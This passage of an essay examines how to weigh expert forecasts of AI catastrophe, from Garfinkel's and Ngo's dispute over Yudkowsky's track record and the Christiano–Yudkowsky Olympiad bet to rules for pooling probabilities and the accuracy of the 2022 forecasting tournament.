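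Other examples look like mistakes only to readers who are unconvinced by the arguments behind them. Yudkowsky recalls that in the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%, and Garfinkel thinks the arguments available then had gaps too large to support that estimate.

### What Garfinkel took back

From the start, Garfinkel had called his examples cherry-picked and said that a complete review would surely look better for Yudkowsky. After a long discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he admitted that he should also have explained how he chose them. He had read old papers and mailing lists, formed the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and used the cases that came to mind first. He realised before publishing that he couldn't show the cases were representative.

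Garfinkel also conceded that he had not properly supported his central thesis. Yudkowsky has probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else and came up with many of the original arguments, both obvious reasons to give him extra weight. Garfinkel believed that the failed predictions at least cancelled out these reasons, but he had done little to weigh the predictions against them. In hindsight, he would have either defended that judgement or presented the post as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability.

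Garfinkel did not withdraw the claim that Yudkowsky's record suggests a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. One critic had compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly school essay that anyone might have written. Garfinkel answered that very few people of that age conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then found an organisation and spend years trying to prevent it. The forecast also closely resembles the one Yudkowsky now makes about AI.

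A selective list like Garfinkel's can prove that someone made certain mistakes, but it can't show how often they were wrong, because it doesn't give the total number of forecasts. Five bad forecasts out of six would be damning, while five out of sixty might be an excellent record.

### The price of entry

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wrote the most influential reply. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident and that many people give his views too much weight. But he thought it plainly false that Yudkowsky deserves no more deference than any other smart person who has studied the subject. He argued that forecasting next year's events is very different from working out what matters in a field that barely exists, and that for the second task "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He added that if nobody could write a similar post about another researcher, that is almost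 always because the researcher never made large claims.

Ngo thinks big-picture deference mainly helps people decide which ideas to take seriously. There are too many ideas to examine them all, so someone who repeatedly points towards important ones is valuable even if her probabilities are off. He says it is hard to appreciate in hindsight how much worse most people would have done in Yudkowsky's position. Ngo cites two pieces of evidence that Yudkowsky pointed people in the right direction: the effective altruism movement's large shift towards his views over the previous decade, and a published list by Paul Christiano, another prominent AI safety researcher, of many points on which he agrees with Yudkowsky.

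That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Many of the people who changed their views had read Yudkowsky or learned the subject from his readers, so Goldman's warning about experts who follow one another applies. Christiano's list counts for more because he also said where he thinks Yudkowsky is wrong, which suggests he judged the points separately.

Ngo's remark about people who make no large claims is harder to answer. Suppose one researcher makes ten bold claims and two prove correct, while a cautious colleague makes none. A list of errors would show eight for the first and none for the second, although only the first told anyone something new. Ngo adds that such lists favour people who publish all-things-considered credences over those who publish personal ones, because all-things-considered credences stay closer to the majority view. If everyone then defers to the people with the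 fewest errors, they may be relying on people who had themselves deferred to others.

Even so, a thinker can be wrong often without being overconfident. If the first researcher gave each of her ten claims a 20% chance, she should have expected two successes, whereas at 90% she should have expected nine. People working in a new field will inevitably make errors, but they don't have to be nearly certain of their claims, and Garfinkel objected mostly to the certainty.

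Another participant in the discussion worried that fewer people will test speculative ideas, which already takes time and money, if a failure also means that others dismiss whatever they say next. This is a good reason to keep reading the arguments of someone whose prediction failed, but it doesn't make her next estimate more accurate.

### Good ideas and good probabilities

Garfinkel replied that Ngo had conflated whether Yudkowsky is an unusually innovative thinker, which Garfinkel did not dispute, with whether people should give his probabilities unusual weight. Generating good ideas and assigning good probabilities are different abilities, so someone can deserve a great deal of attention for their ideas and only ordinary weight for their probabilities. By 2022 the movement had already accepted that AI risk was worth taking seriously. The open question was whether the chance of everyone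 dying soon was nearer to 5% or 99%, and being good at spotting neglected ideas does not help much in answering it.

Ngo answered that few decisions depend on such numbers. Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, had asked him whether there should be an organisation dedicated to solving Yudkowsky's health problems. Ngo argued that its value depends mainly on whether a few key claims behind Yudkowsky's research agenda are true. If Yudkowsky gives them a 90% chance and everyone else in the field gives them 10%, a funder who treats him like any other researcher would use about 10%. A funder who halves his estimate to correct for overconfidence, then gives him 30% of the total weight, gets 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or about 20%. This only doubles the organisation's estimated value, which Ngo considers a small change compared with the funder's other uncertainties.

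Shah thought this was a crazy way to compare projects, and had already given an example in which the probabilities make an enormous difference. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at 99.99%. Preventing a pandemic that would end humanity matters in the long run only if AI doesn't end it anyway. Humanity has a one in 10,000 chance of surviving AI if Yudkowsky's figure is right, and a one in two chance if the risk is 50%, so pandemic research is worth 5,000 times as much to someone who believes the 50% figure. Ngo suspected that Yudkowsky's real estimate was about 95%. The research would then be worth ten times as much to the person at 50%, which is still enough to change where a funder sends money.

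Ngo then argued that a person deciding what to do should divide her resources among several worldviews, rather than average their probabilities, and spend each share on what matters most according to that worldview. Some of the time that new researchers spend on training might go to Yudkowsky's priorities, but these would not take all the money from pandemic research. How extreme his probabilities are would then matter less, because greater certainty would not increase his share.

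Shah accepted this as a reasonable way to defer but pointed out that someone still has to set the shares. Cutting a worldview from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of all resources, and Garfinkel's post can be read as advice to make such a cut. By this stage both men were discussing how large Yudkowsky's share should be. Ngo gave Yudkowsky's worldview a 15–20% chance of being right.

### Can anyone score Yudkowsky?

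A month before Garfinkel's post, the pseudonymous forecaster Jotto999 had criticised Yudkowsky on different grounds. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) objected that he presented himself as good at foreseeing events while avoiding forecasts that anyone could score. Yudkowsky had said, for instance, that later events made him look better than Hanson in their debate. He had also mocked Metaculus users for bringing forward their date for an early form of general AI after DeepMind announced Gato, a single system that could perform many tasks.

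Daniel Kokotajlo thought the accusation went too far because Yudkowsky had never literally claimed a great forecasting record. Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied" after Kokotajlo pointed this out. Kokotajlo also agreed with Yudkowsky that forecasters should have predicted Gato, since it combined methods that were already public. But he said it was reasonable for outsiders to defer to Metaculus on AI rather than to Yudkowsky or himself.

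David Johnston, one of the forecasters, explained why he had moved his date from 2034 to 2026. The question required a single system that could both handle language tasks and play a game. He had doubted that anyone would bother to build one, and Gato removed that doubt. His change was therefore partly about what researchers would choose to work on, and didn't show that he had misjudged how fast AI was improving. If Yudkowsky had entered his own date before the announcement, readers could have compared the two forecasts directly.

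Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, accused Jotto999 of a double standard. Jotto999 had insisted that a track record means a long series of scored forecasts, then shared Garfinkel's post, which used unscored predictions to argue that Yudkowsky's record was bad. Almost nobody in the field has such a record, yet Jotto999 had singled out Yudkowsky. Jotto999 replied that he would treat any pundit the same way. He said that if people without scores suggest they have been anticipating things well, it is fair to mention their statements that look wrong.

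Both points can hold if people count hits and misses alike. If Yudkowsky's early belief in AI's importance counts in his favor without a formal score, then his nanotechnology forecast should count against him on the same terms. Bensinger agreed that more numbers from all the participants would have helped, but he thought a hundred forecasts of AI test results would supply only 1–10% of the evidence needed to judge someone's thinking about AGI. Jotto999 would rely on such records far more.

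The argument over who won the 2008 debate shows how much unscored predictions leave open to interpretation. In the comments under Jotto999's post, Christiano gave Yudkowsky a clear win for expecting faster AI progress, and called Hanson's method for reaching a 300-year timeline crazy. Another commenter recalled that Hanson had expected AI to use Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before it could use ordinary human writing. Language models have since done the reverse. But Christiano thought the central claim, that a tiny group could suddenly take over the world, looked even less plausible than it had in 2008, since AI projects now cost billions of dollars.

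Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed about the tiny group. He recalled that OpenAI had only about thirty people when it released its language model GPT-2 and perhaps sixty when it released GPT-3, and he expected teams of about ten to keep making leading advances. Ten months later, another commenter counted nearly 300 names on GPT-4's contributor list. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view and said he had already been moving away from it. His rough prediction about team sizes had come closer to being settled in a year than the question of who won the debate had in fourteen.

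### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano had been trying to get such predictions from Yudkowsky directly. Christiano expects AI to transform the world through fast but continuous growth, with many visible signs on the way, while Yudkowsky expects something closer to business as usual until a sudden end. In a long exchange in 2021, Christiano offered to bet about almost anything, but both men forecast the next few years mostly by extending current trends, so they struggled to find a question on which they differed. Christiano objected that if they made the same predictions, Yudkowsky couldn't later claim the outcome as evidence for his view.

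They did find one disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual six-problem contest for secondary-school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the chance that an AI would win gold at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025 at 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years, but Yudkowsky gave no number for that.

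In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. Both scored 35 out of 42 (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*), just enough for gold. According to a comment under the original post, Christiano confirmed the result and a prediction market on the bet resolved "yes".

Yudkowsky won, but both men had thought a gold medal unlikely. His Brier score for the question is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, while anyone who said 50% would have done better, with 0.25. Yudkowsky's forecast gave the outcome twice the probability that Christiano's did, which Christiano called one bit of epistemic credit, where a bit is a doubling of the odds. Had no AI won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given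 it 84%.

Someone who trusted both equally at first and applied this rule mechanically would now give Yudkowsky two thirds of the weight. Christiano at first wrote that the weights should change this way. A commenter objected that neither man had spent much effort on the question and proposed multiplying Yudkowsky's relative weight by about 1.05 instead, which would give him 51%. Christiano largely agreed. The bet compared a few hours of thought by each man about a field he had never worked in, and had little to do with their main disagreement about how AI will transform the world.

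Bets at such low probabilities are also a slow way to learn whom to trust. If 16% were exactly right, Yudkowsky would gain one bit 16% of the time and lose about 0.13 bits the other 84%, for an average gain of 0.05 bits. He would need about twenty independent bets like this one to gain a single bit on average.

Christiano had expected to learn much more about AI than about Yudkowsky from the result. If an AI won gold, he expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a very abrupt take-off from 30% to 50%.

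His own account of the 8% shows how expertise can mislead a forecaster. He had competed in the IMO as a student, and he first thought a gold by 2025 was out of the question. In a long comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he explained that he raised his estimate within a week after looking at past problems and medal thresholds, without seeing any new AI results. He thought he had overestimated the difficulty because the problems came from his own field. He also admitted that AI mathematics had progressed faster than in about 90% of the possibilities he had considered, so his error went beyond the contest.

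The result also depended on the choice of problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by a coach of the US team and found that only one other contest since 2000 had at least five of its six problems rated medium or easier. The five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was one of the three hardest since 2000. Epoch AI considered the systems' reliability the main achievement, since each submitted a single attempt and made no logical errors on the five. If a hard problem had replaced one of the easier ones, the same systems might have missed gold, and Christiano would then have gained his eighth of a bit.

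### Perceptive or merely early?

The best evidence for Yudkowsky's judgment is that he took advanced AI seriously when few others did. But if an idea turns out well, an early believer who saw its merits before others could looks the same as one who became confident before the evidence justified it.

Suppose a perceptive thinker embraces 80% of the startling ideas that later prove right and 20% of those that prove wrong, while an overconfident thinker embraces 80% of both. Both are equally likely to have embraced an idea that proved right, so one early success doesn't help a listener tell which kind of thinker she has found. But the overconfident thinker is four times as likely to have embraced an idea that proved wrong. If the listener initially thought the two kinds equally likely, then after one success and one such failure she should put the chance that she has found the perceptive one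 at 20%.

A third, conventional thinker might embrace only 5% of startling ideas, right or wrong. Either of the other two would be sixteen times as likely as him to have the early success. Ngo is mostly making this comparison when he says that Yudkowsky stands out from people who never claimed anything. Garfinkel is comparing Yudkowsky with someone who is merely bold, and the failures matter more in that comparison.

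The missing evidence is the startling ideas that Yudkowsky considered and rejected. In the example, the perceptive thinker is four times as likely to reject a wrong idea, so one rejection cancels out one failure. Garfinkel's list contains only predictions that Yudkowsky made, so it could not include rejected ideas. They are also hard to collect, because people seldom publish essays about technologies they don't expect to matter.

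Garfinkel is also cautious about pioneers because they may be attached to the theories that made their names, and they have had less occasion to show that they can change their minds. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, at first publicly dismissed AI risk, but later took it seriously and wrote an analysis of why he had been dismissive. Garfinkel counts this in favour of Karnofsky's judgement. The written analysis lets readers check whether Karnofsky had better reasons for changing his mind than following the crowd.

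A pioneer's advantage also shrinks as other people study the subject. Garfinkel doubts that the first person to take the Covid-19 lab-leak theory seriously is now the best judge of it, because many others have examined the evidence since. One of Yudkowsky's defenders in the discussion came close to making the same point about him. The defender thought that Yudkowsky was probably the best person to listen to on AGI and its risks from about 2004 to 2014, except perhaps for Bostrom, and would still have ranked him in the top ten after that. But he advised people to move their own probabilities towards Yudkowsky's, not to adopt his.

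## Two views for when records cannot settle whom to trust: pool the experts, or withhold confidence

Anyone who moves partway towards Yudkowsky's probabilities has to decide how far to move, and there are no scores for forecasts about 2100 to settle the question. One response is to combine the probabilities of all the relevant experts, including dissenters, and adopt the result. Another is to accept that nobody can yet rank the experts, and to put little confidence in any of their numbers.

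### The case for adopting the pooled opinion

Gregory Lewis, a former doctor who went on to study catastrophic biological risks, defends a strong form of pooling. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that in virtually all cases people should believe whatever an idealised consensus of experts implies, and should give their own conviction no more weight than the opinion of one other person equally well placed to judge.

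He starts with Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. They have told each other all their reasons and still disagree. An outsider who knows nothing about trees should say 60%, because he has no reason to favour either. Over thousands of such trees, he would make smaller errors this way than by siding with one person. Adam and Beatrice know everything the outsider knows, including that each is equally likely to be mistaken, so they should move to 60% too.

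Lewis argues that Adam can set aside what he knows about leaves because his 80% already summarises that knowledge. If Adam averages the two numbers and then moves back towards "oak" because the leaves look convincing, he counts that evidence twice.

If forecasters' errors are independent and centred on the truth, the typical error of their average shrinks with the square root of their number, so averaging 100 people makes it a tenth as large as one person's. AI forecasters' errors probably aren't independent, since many have read the same essays. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of 0.25, averaging 100 of them only halves the typical error, and adding thousands more barely helps. Pooling can still be worthwhile, and FRI measured a gain from it in the XPT.

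When some people know more than others, Lewis would move his view closer to that of the better informed. He compares a specialist's judgement to an atomic clock and a layperson's to a sundial, which adds nothing for someone who has already read the clock.

Finally, Lewis imagines a population of perfect reasoners who all hold the same correct probability. Each then loses some information, picks up some biases and forgets the answer. If they are all equally impaired, their best guess is the middle of their new opinions. If the least impaired give higher numbers than the rest, the forgotten answer was probably higher still. If even the least impaired disagree widely, they should all be very unsure. Lewis thinks we are in a similar position, so he recommends finding the people most likely to be experts on the question, believing them if they agree, and holding no answer confidently if they don't.

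One objection is that the rule undermines itself. Lewis admits that only a minority of the relevant philosophers accept views like his, so a modest person should apparently defer to the majority and become less modest. He has no complete answer, and does not apply the rule to itself.

### How far a contrarian should move the consensus

Lewis thinks the best contrarians resemble venture capitalists. Their bold guesses succeed more often than chance, but still fail more often than not. When such a person attacks a consensus, listeners should trust it less without adopting the contrarian's view. Someone who would normally be 95% confident in a consensus might drop to 80%. This is close to the weight Ngo gives Yudkowsky's worldview.

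Contrarians often believe they have evidence the experts have missed. They can test this by showing the evidence to the experts and seeing how many change their minds. Lewis also suggests a bet, in which a contrarian and a sceptic choose an expert to read the contrarian's argument, and whoever wrongly predicts the expert's reaction pays for the expert's time.

FRI's 2023 project nearly ran this test on both sides at once. Neither group's median moved far in eight weeks, so by Lewis's standard each side should have concluded that its arguments were weaker than it had thought. But either side could reply that its opponents were not the right experts to judge those arguments.

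Lewis asks people who dismiss a group of experts in this way how they are better. Pointing out that AI researchers keep changing their dates for AGI shows that the researchers are fallible, but unless the critic has a better record, it does not show that anyone should prefer the critic's date to theirs.

### Someone has to choose the experts

In a public discussion in 2018, Lewis and Habryka disagreed about how well people can follow this advice. Habryka accepted much of the philosophy but thought that applying it naively would go wrong, starting with the choice of experts. For example, theologians have thought the most about whether God exists, and most of them say yes. Lewis added that philosophers in general tend towards atheism, while philosophers of religion tend towards belief, perhaps because believers are drawn to the subject. He conceded that people can "gerrymander" the group of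 experts until it gives the answer they wanted.

Another of Lewis's examples is closer to AI. Someone in the early 1940s who asked whether vastly more powerful explosives were coming would probably have heard "no" from experts on explosives and "yes" from the physicists of the Manhattan Project. To choose between them, she would have had to work out whether the question was about explosives or physics. Lewis suggests looking for signs that one group has persuaded the other, or for a third party with access to both. Here, the American and German governments both acted as if the physicists might be right.

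People forecasting AI risk face the same choice. In the XPT, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI about eight times as high as the median superforecaster did, so a pooled estimate depends heavily on which group is pooled. Lewis wants people to rely less on their private judgement, but they still have to use it to choose the panel. He replies that most people would still do better this way than by forming their own views. That is plausible for a newcomer who would otherwise follow the first famous person she reads, but it is less helpful to someone who already intends to defer and wants to know which panel to follow.

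Habryka also thought that the right amount of modesty depends on the field. If a stranger claims to have disproved a famous mathematical result, he is almost certainly wrong, because mathematicians have methods that work. But if someone had searched the web and concluded, against the CIA, that Iraq had no chemical weapons, Habryka would have given that person a 20–30% chance of being right. He knew of no large class of experts who reliably answered such questions. Lewis thought that a couple of hours of searching should hardly change anyone's mind, including the searcher's. Forecasts of AI catastrophe resemble the question about Iraq more than the one about mathematics, so if Habryka is right, an outsider's dissent deserves more attention there than Lewis would give it.

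They disagreed most about whether people can improve on the average expert. Habryka wanted to look at how each expert reaches conclusions, for example whether they make rough numerical estimates, and to trust those with better methods. He would rather have a building designed by a physicist who has watched one go up than by a builder who has learned only by trial and error. Lewis suspected that Habryka overrated the people around him, and asked for public records of their success. Where no records exist, Habryka's approach depends on the listener's own idea of good reasoning, a problem it shares with Larsen's case against superforecasters.

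### The pooling rule decides how much a dissenter matters

Even after choosing a panel, someone has to choose how to combine its forecasts. If one expert gives a 1% chance of catastrophe and another gives 50%, the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is 25.5%. A common alternative is the geometric mean of odds, which works as follows:

1. Turn each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). Here, 1% becomes 1/99, or 0.0101, and 50% becomes 1.
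2. Multiply the odds together and take the square root, or the *n*th root for *n* experts. This gives 0.1005.
3. Turn the result back into a probability by dividing it by one plus itself: 0.1005/1.1005, or about 9%.

The choice matters even more when a single dissenter faces a united panel.

| Panel | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert at 1%, one at 50% | 25.5% | 9.1% | 25.5% |
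| Ten at 1%, one at 50% | 5.5% | 1.5% | 1% |
| Ten at 1%, one at 99% | 9.9% | 2.3% | 1% |
| Ten at 50%, one at 0.01% | 45.5% | 30.2% | 50% |

In these panels, a lone dissenter does not move the median, however extreme their forecast. A lone pessimist on a calm panel has the most influence under the arithmetic mean, while a lone, very confident sceptic on a worried panel has the most under the geometric mean of odds. An expert who gives a probability of exactly zero brings the geometric mean down to zero unless another expert gives exactly one. An organiser who knows roughly what the panelists believe can therefore favour one side by choosing the pooling method, even though that choice looks purely technical.

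The arithmetic and geometric means suit different explanations of the disagreement. If one of the two experts has the right model of AI and the listener can't tell which, the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, and the arithmetic mean gives her 25.5%. If instead both experts are reading the same evidence imperfectly, each may be as likely to overstate the odds tenfold as to understate them tenfold. Such errors tend to cancel out in the geometric mean of the odds, because it averages their logarithms. Disagreements about AI risk probably have both causes, so neither mean is clearly right.

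In the contest essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6% and found it more likely than not that the risk is below 3%. Bates argued that "means are misleading" when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. In the forum discussion, a reader objected that the essay was far too confident in the geometric mean. Bates agreed that there was a reasonable argument for simple means, but still considered the geometric mean of odds a sound default.

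An arithmetic mean can be a misleading description and still be the right number for a decision. If there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%, we probably live in a safe world, but the overall chance of disaster is 5.1%. Anyone who must act before finding out which risk level is correct should use that figure.

### Counting one opinion twice

All these rules treat each forecast as a separate opinion, which goes wrong if the experts have already deferred to one another. Lewis illustrates this by adding a third person, Charlie, to the oak example. Beatrice, who first thought 40%, has taken the modest advice and moved to 60%, while Adam has stayed at 80%. Charlie works out 40% for himself, then averages it with the other two's current numbers and gets 60%. The three original opinions average only 53%. Charlie's figure is higher because he has counted Adam one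 and a half times, once directly and half again through Beatrice.

The error grows if an outsider now polls all three and averages their answers of 80%, 60% and 60% to get 67%. Adam's original opinion supplies two thirds of the weight in that number, although he is one of three equally good judges. He gained the extra influence by refusing to move, and he is the only one who may have behaved unreasonably. A stubborn forecaster in a modest community can have the same effect.

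People who speak early gain influence too. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* described an unpublished simulation in which people guess a cow's weight one after another, each mixing their own observation with the average guess so far. The more they defer, the more slowly the crowd approaches the true weight, because early guesses keep more influence over the average. If everyone counts the average so far and their own observation equally, the first person's guess still makes up about 11% of the average after 100 people, compared with 1% if nobody defers.

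Lewis recommends that people publish their personal credences but act on their all-things-considered ones. Larsen also wants people to publish their personal credences, but Lewis thinks this makes deference work better. He accepts that somebody has to do original work, since a community in which everyone defers would discover nothing. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own theories in public but says that if he were made dictator, he should carry out the consensus policy.

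Lewis doubts that the effective altruism and rationalist communities behave like this. He thinks their members are too quick to overrule outside experts, yet defer heavily to a few leaders of their own. If so, a survey of those communities would mostly reflect a few people's opinions.

### When outsiders cannot rank the experts

Lewis's method requires some way of recognising expertise. Nguyen (2020), in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, considers fields where outsiders have no such way. In most fields, outsiders can see some results. A driver knows whether the mechanic has fixed her car. A layperson can't judge the findings of particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on those findings, and anyone can see that reactors work. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if outsiders can't judge its results and no field they can judge depends on those results. His likeliest examples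 are morality and art, and he suggests macroeconomics as a possibility. He calls a field that is very hard, but not impossible, to check a cognitive swamp, and thinks high finance was one before the mortgage crash.

Nguyen argues that experts can still be useful on an island, because people who know something about the subject can learn from those who know more. A student may notice, for instance, that her adviser keeps producing better arguments than she does. But an island can't have what he calls a public license, a way of ranking experts that everyone accepts, because people who disagree about the subject will also disagree about who understands it. Those with poor judgement will tend to choose poor advisers, who then reinforce their mistakes. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can trap even honest, careful people.

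Anyone can check a test score, so short-range AI forecasting is not an island. Forecasts for 2100 look more like a swamp. Short-range questions could link these forecasts to something outsiders can check, as reactors do for particle physics, but the link seems weak. FRI expected one of the best questions from its 2023 project to narrow the disagreement only slightly. Nguyen's account also fits the argument between Larsen and his critic, who could not agree on what good reasoning about AI looks like.

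Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, extends the worry to established sciences such as climatology. He argues that in a long-running dispute, novices need expertise even to use the five kinds of evidence that Goldman offered them:

- **Arguments.** Goldman had warned about practised debaters. Levy expects them to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too.
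- **Agreement.** Scientists constantly and properly rely on one another. How much reliance is healthy varies between fields, and outsiders don't know the local norms, so they can't tell whether the experts are independent enough.
- **Appraisals.** The novice must decide which appraisers to trust, and both sides may have impressive credentials.
- **Interests.** Each side accuses the other. Climate sceptics say that researchers depend on grants, and it takes knowledge of the field to see why that is less corrupting than industry money.
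- **Track records.** The experts themselves may dispute what happened, as they still do over the effects of Covid-19 lockdowns.

Philosophers call judging questions outside one's own field of expertise epistemic trespassing, and experts who do it are often unreliable. Levy thinks novices who try to settle expert disputes are doing much the same thing.

Levy is partly right about AI. Nobody needed expertise to see that an AI had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, but people still argued about how much the medal revealed about AI and who had won the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson. A novice can check the result without being able to judge what follows from it. Levy also remarks that where a record is clear, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute. That seems too pessimistic for AI, where forecasters are still building their records and each year's results give novices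 new evidence.

In Levy's account, people in practice extend their trust from sources they already rely on to new ones, which works well if they start with good sources. He therefore wants to improve the signals people depend on, not have them trust nobody. When towns grew too large for buyers to know every seller, governments and trade associations found ways to vouch for goods, and Levy wants equivalents for information. Public scoring of forecasts is one candidate, at least for questions that resolve.

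### Are the probabilities worth using at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that numerical estimates of extinction risk are speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". They accept that any evidence about extinction has to be somewhat speculative, since waiting for concrete evidence may leave it too late to act. But they point out that governments have to set priorities and don't put much effort into other speculative risks, such as alien invasion.

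Their objection covers forecasts of events that are rare, unique or far in the future, unless the system involved is purely physical. The exception makes sense because an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth from its orbit and the laws of motion. An insurer can estimate the risk of frequent events, such as car accidents, by counting past cases. Forecasters of extinction by AI have no accepted theory and no past cases, so they have to rely on judgement that nobody can test on similar outcomes. Pooling a hundred such forecasts may cancel some individual errors but can't reveal an error that most of the forecasters share.

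Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should choose policies that are compatible with many estimates of the risk and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They also argue that restrictive policies are likely to increase existential risk. This claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument because it is also a forecast about a rare event in a system that is not purely physical. No one can be confident that restrictions would raise the risk if it can't be estimated.

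A government that sets the probabilities aside must still decide whether to allow a powerful AI system, and allowing it means acting as though the risk were low enough to accept. Declining to weigh the experts therefore tends to favour whatever happens by default. Companies can usually release software without first proving that it is safe, so waiting for reliable probabilities usually means letting development continue. Under rules like those for new medicines, the same lack of evidence would keep the system off the market, so who bears the burden of proof can matter as much as which experts the government believes.

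### A policymaker with a split panel

Suppose a minister's advisers disagree about the chance of an AI disaster that would cost $10 trillion. Half of them put it at 1% and half at 50%. She is considering measures that would each reduce the chance by a tenth of its current value, so the expected saving from each is a tenth of the probability multiplied by $10 trillion.

| Probability she uses | Expected saving |
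|---|---|
| 1%, the calmer half | $10 billion |
| 9.1%, geometric mean of odds | $91 billion |
| 25.5%, arithmetic mean | $255 billion |
| 50%, the more worried half | $500 billion |

If she follows Lewis, she first asks whether either half knows more about this particular question. If she can't tell, she pools their forecasts and holds the result tentatively, because the experts are so divided. A measure that costs $5 billion is then clearly worthwhile and one that costs $600 billion is not. At $150 billion, the measure is worthwhile if she pools with the arithmetic mean but not if she uses the geometric mean, and Lewis's argument for pooling does not settle which to use.

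If Nguyen's account applies, she should not expect to find an arbiter both halves accept, and appealing to "the experts" will not end the argument. Levy would advise improving the institutions that vouch for experts, which may help her successors more than it helps her. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask whether each measure does any good if the risk is close to zero, so even the $5 billion measure would need some other benefit, such as preventing ordinary software failures. Their test helps find policies that both halves can support, but even if the more worried advisers are right, it would reject the $150 billion measure unless its other benefits were worth that much.

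The minister can at least choose the panel and the pooling rule before she sees any forecasts, which makes it harder to steer the result toward the answer she wants. She can also publish the two halves' estimates beside the pooled figure, since none of her advisers believes the risk is 9% or 25.5%.

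## Who has been wrong about AI progress, and in which direction

The minister could also ask which of her advisers have been wrong about AI before, but the answer depends on which predictions she checks. Panels answering set questions about benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, have mostly expected scores that were too low, while people who volunteered predictions in public have mostly expected too much. Part of each pattern comes from how the questions were chosen and the answers collected.

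### The 2022 tournament, three years on

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known outcomes. They covered biological and nuclear weapons, clean energy and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares forecasts with results on four tests of AI: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what AI systems later achieved.

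| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For a test score, these figures make sense only as the chance of a result at least that high. A well-calibrated forecaster would average about 50%, not nearly 100%, because results would land above her median estimate as often as below it. By that standard, the domain experts were close on QuALITY and too low on the rest, while the superforecasters were much too low on everything. But the four misses are not independent, because better language models explain all of them.

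Low expectations about spending on AI training may have contributed. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares participants' forecasts of this spending with estimates from Epoch AI. The superforecasters expected it to grow by 6–11% a year and the experts by 6–20%, while Epoch AI's range was 34–91%. Spending takes more than six and a half years to double at 11% annual growth, but less than two and a half at 34%. The comparison is limited because Epoch AI's figures are also estimates, and because so few AI specialists answered these questions that the expert group includes people from other fields.

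Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the domain experts were further off than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but only AI advanced quickly enough to make their forecasts the more accurate ones. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about technology in their own field.

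Across all the resolved questions, the groups of participants were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Knowledge or practice helped up to a point, since a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

However, individual participants did not beat two very simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. A forecaster could therefore score well overall while missing the rapid change in AI, the subject people most wanted to learn about from the tournament.

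Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move an average forecaster to roughly the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, and none that they beat trend extrapolation.

### Accuracy now and fear of 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had hoped that accuracy on short-range forecasts would show whose long-range estimates to trust, since argument had failed to settle the dispute. It divided participants into four equal groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

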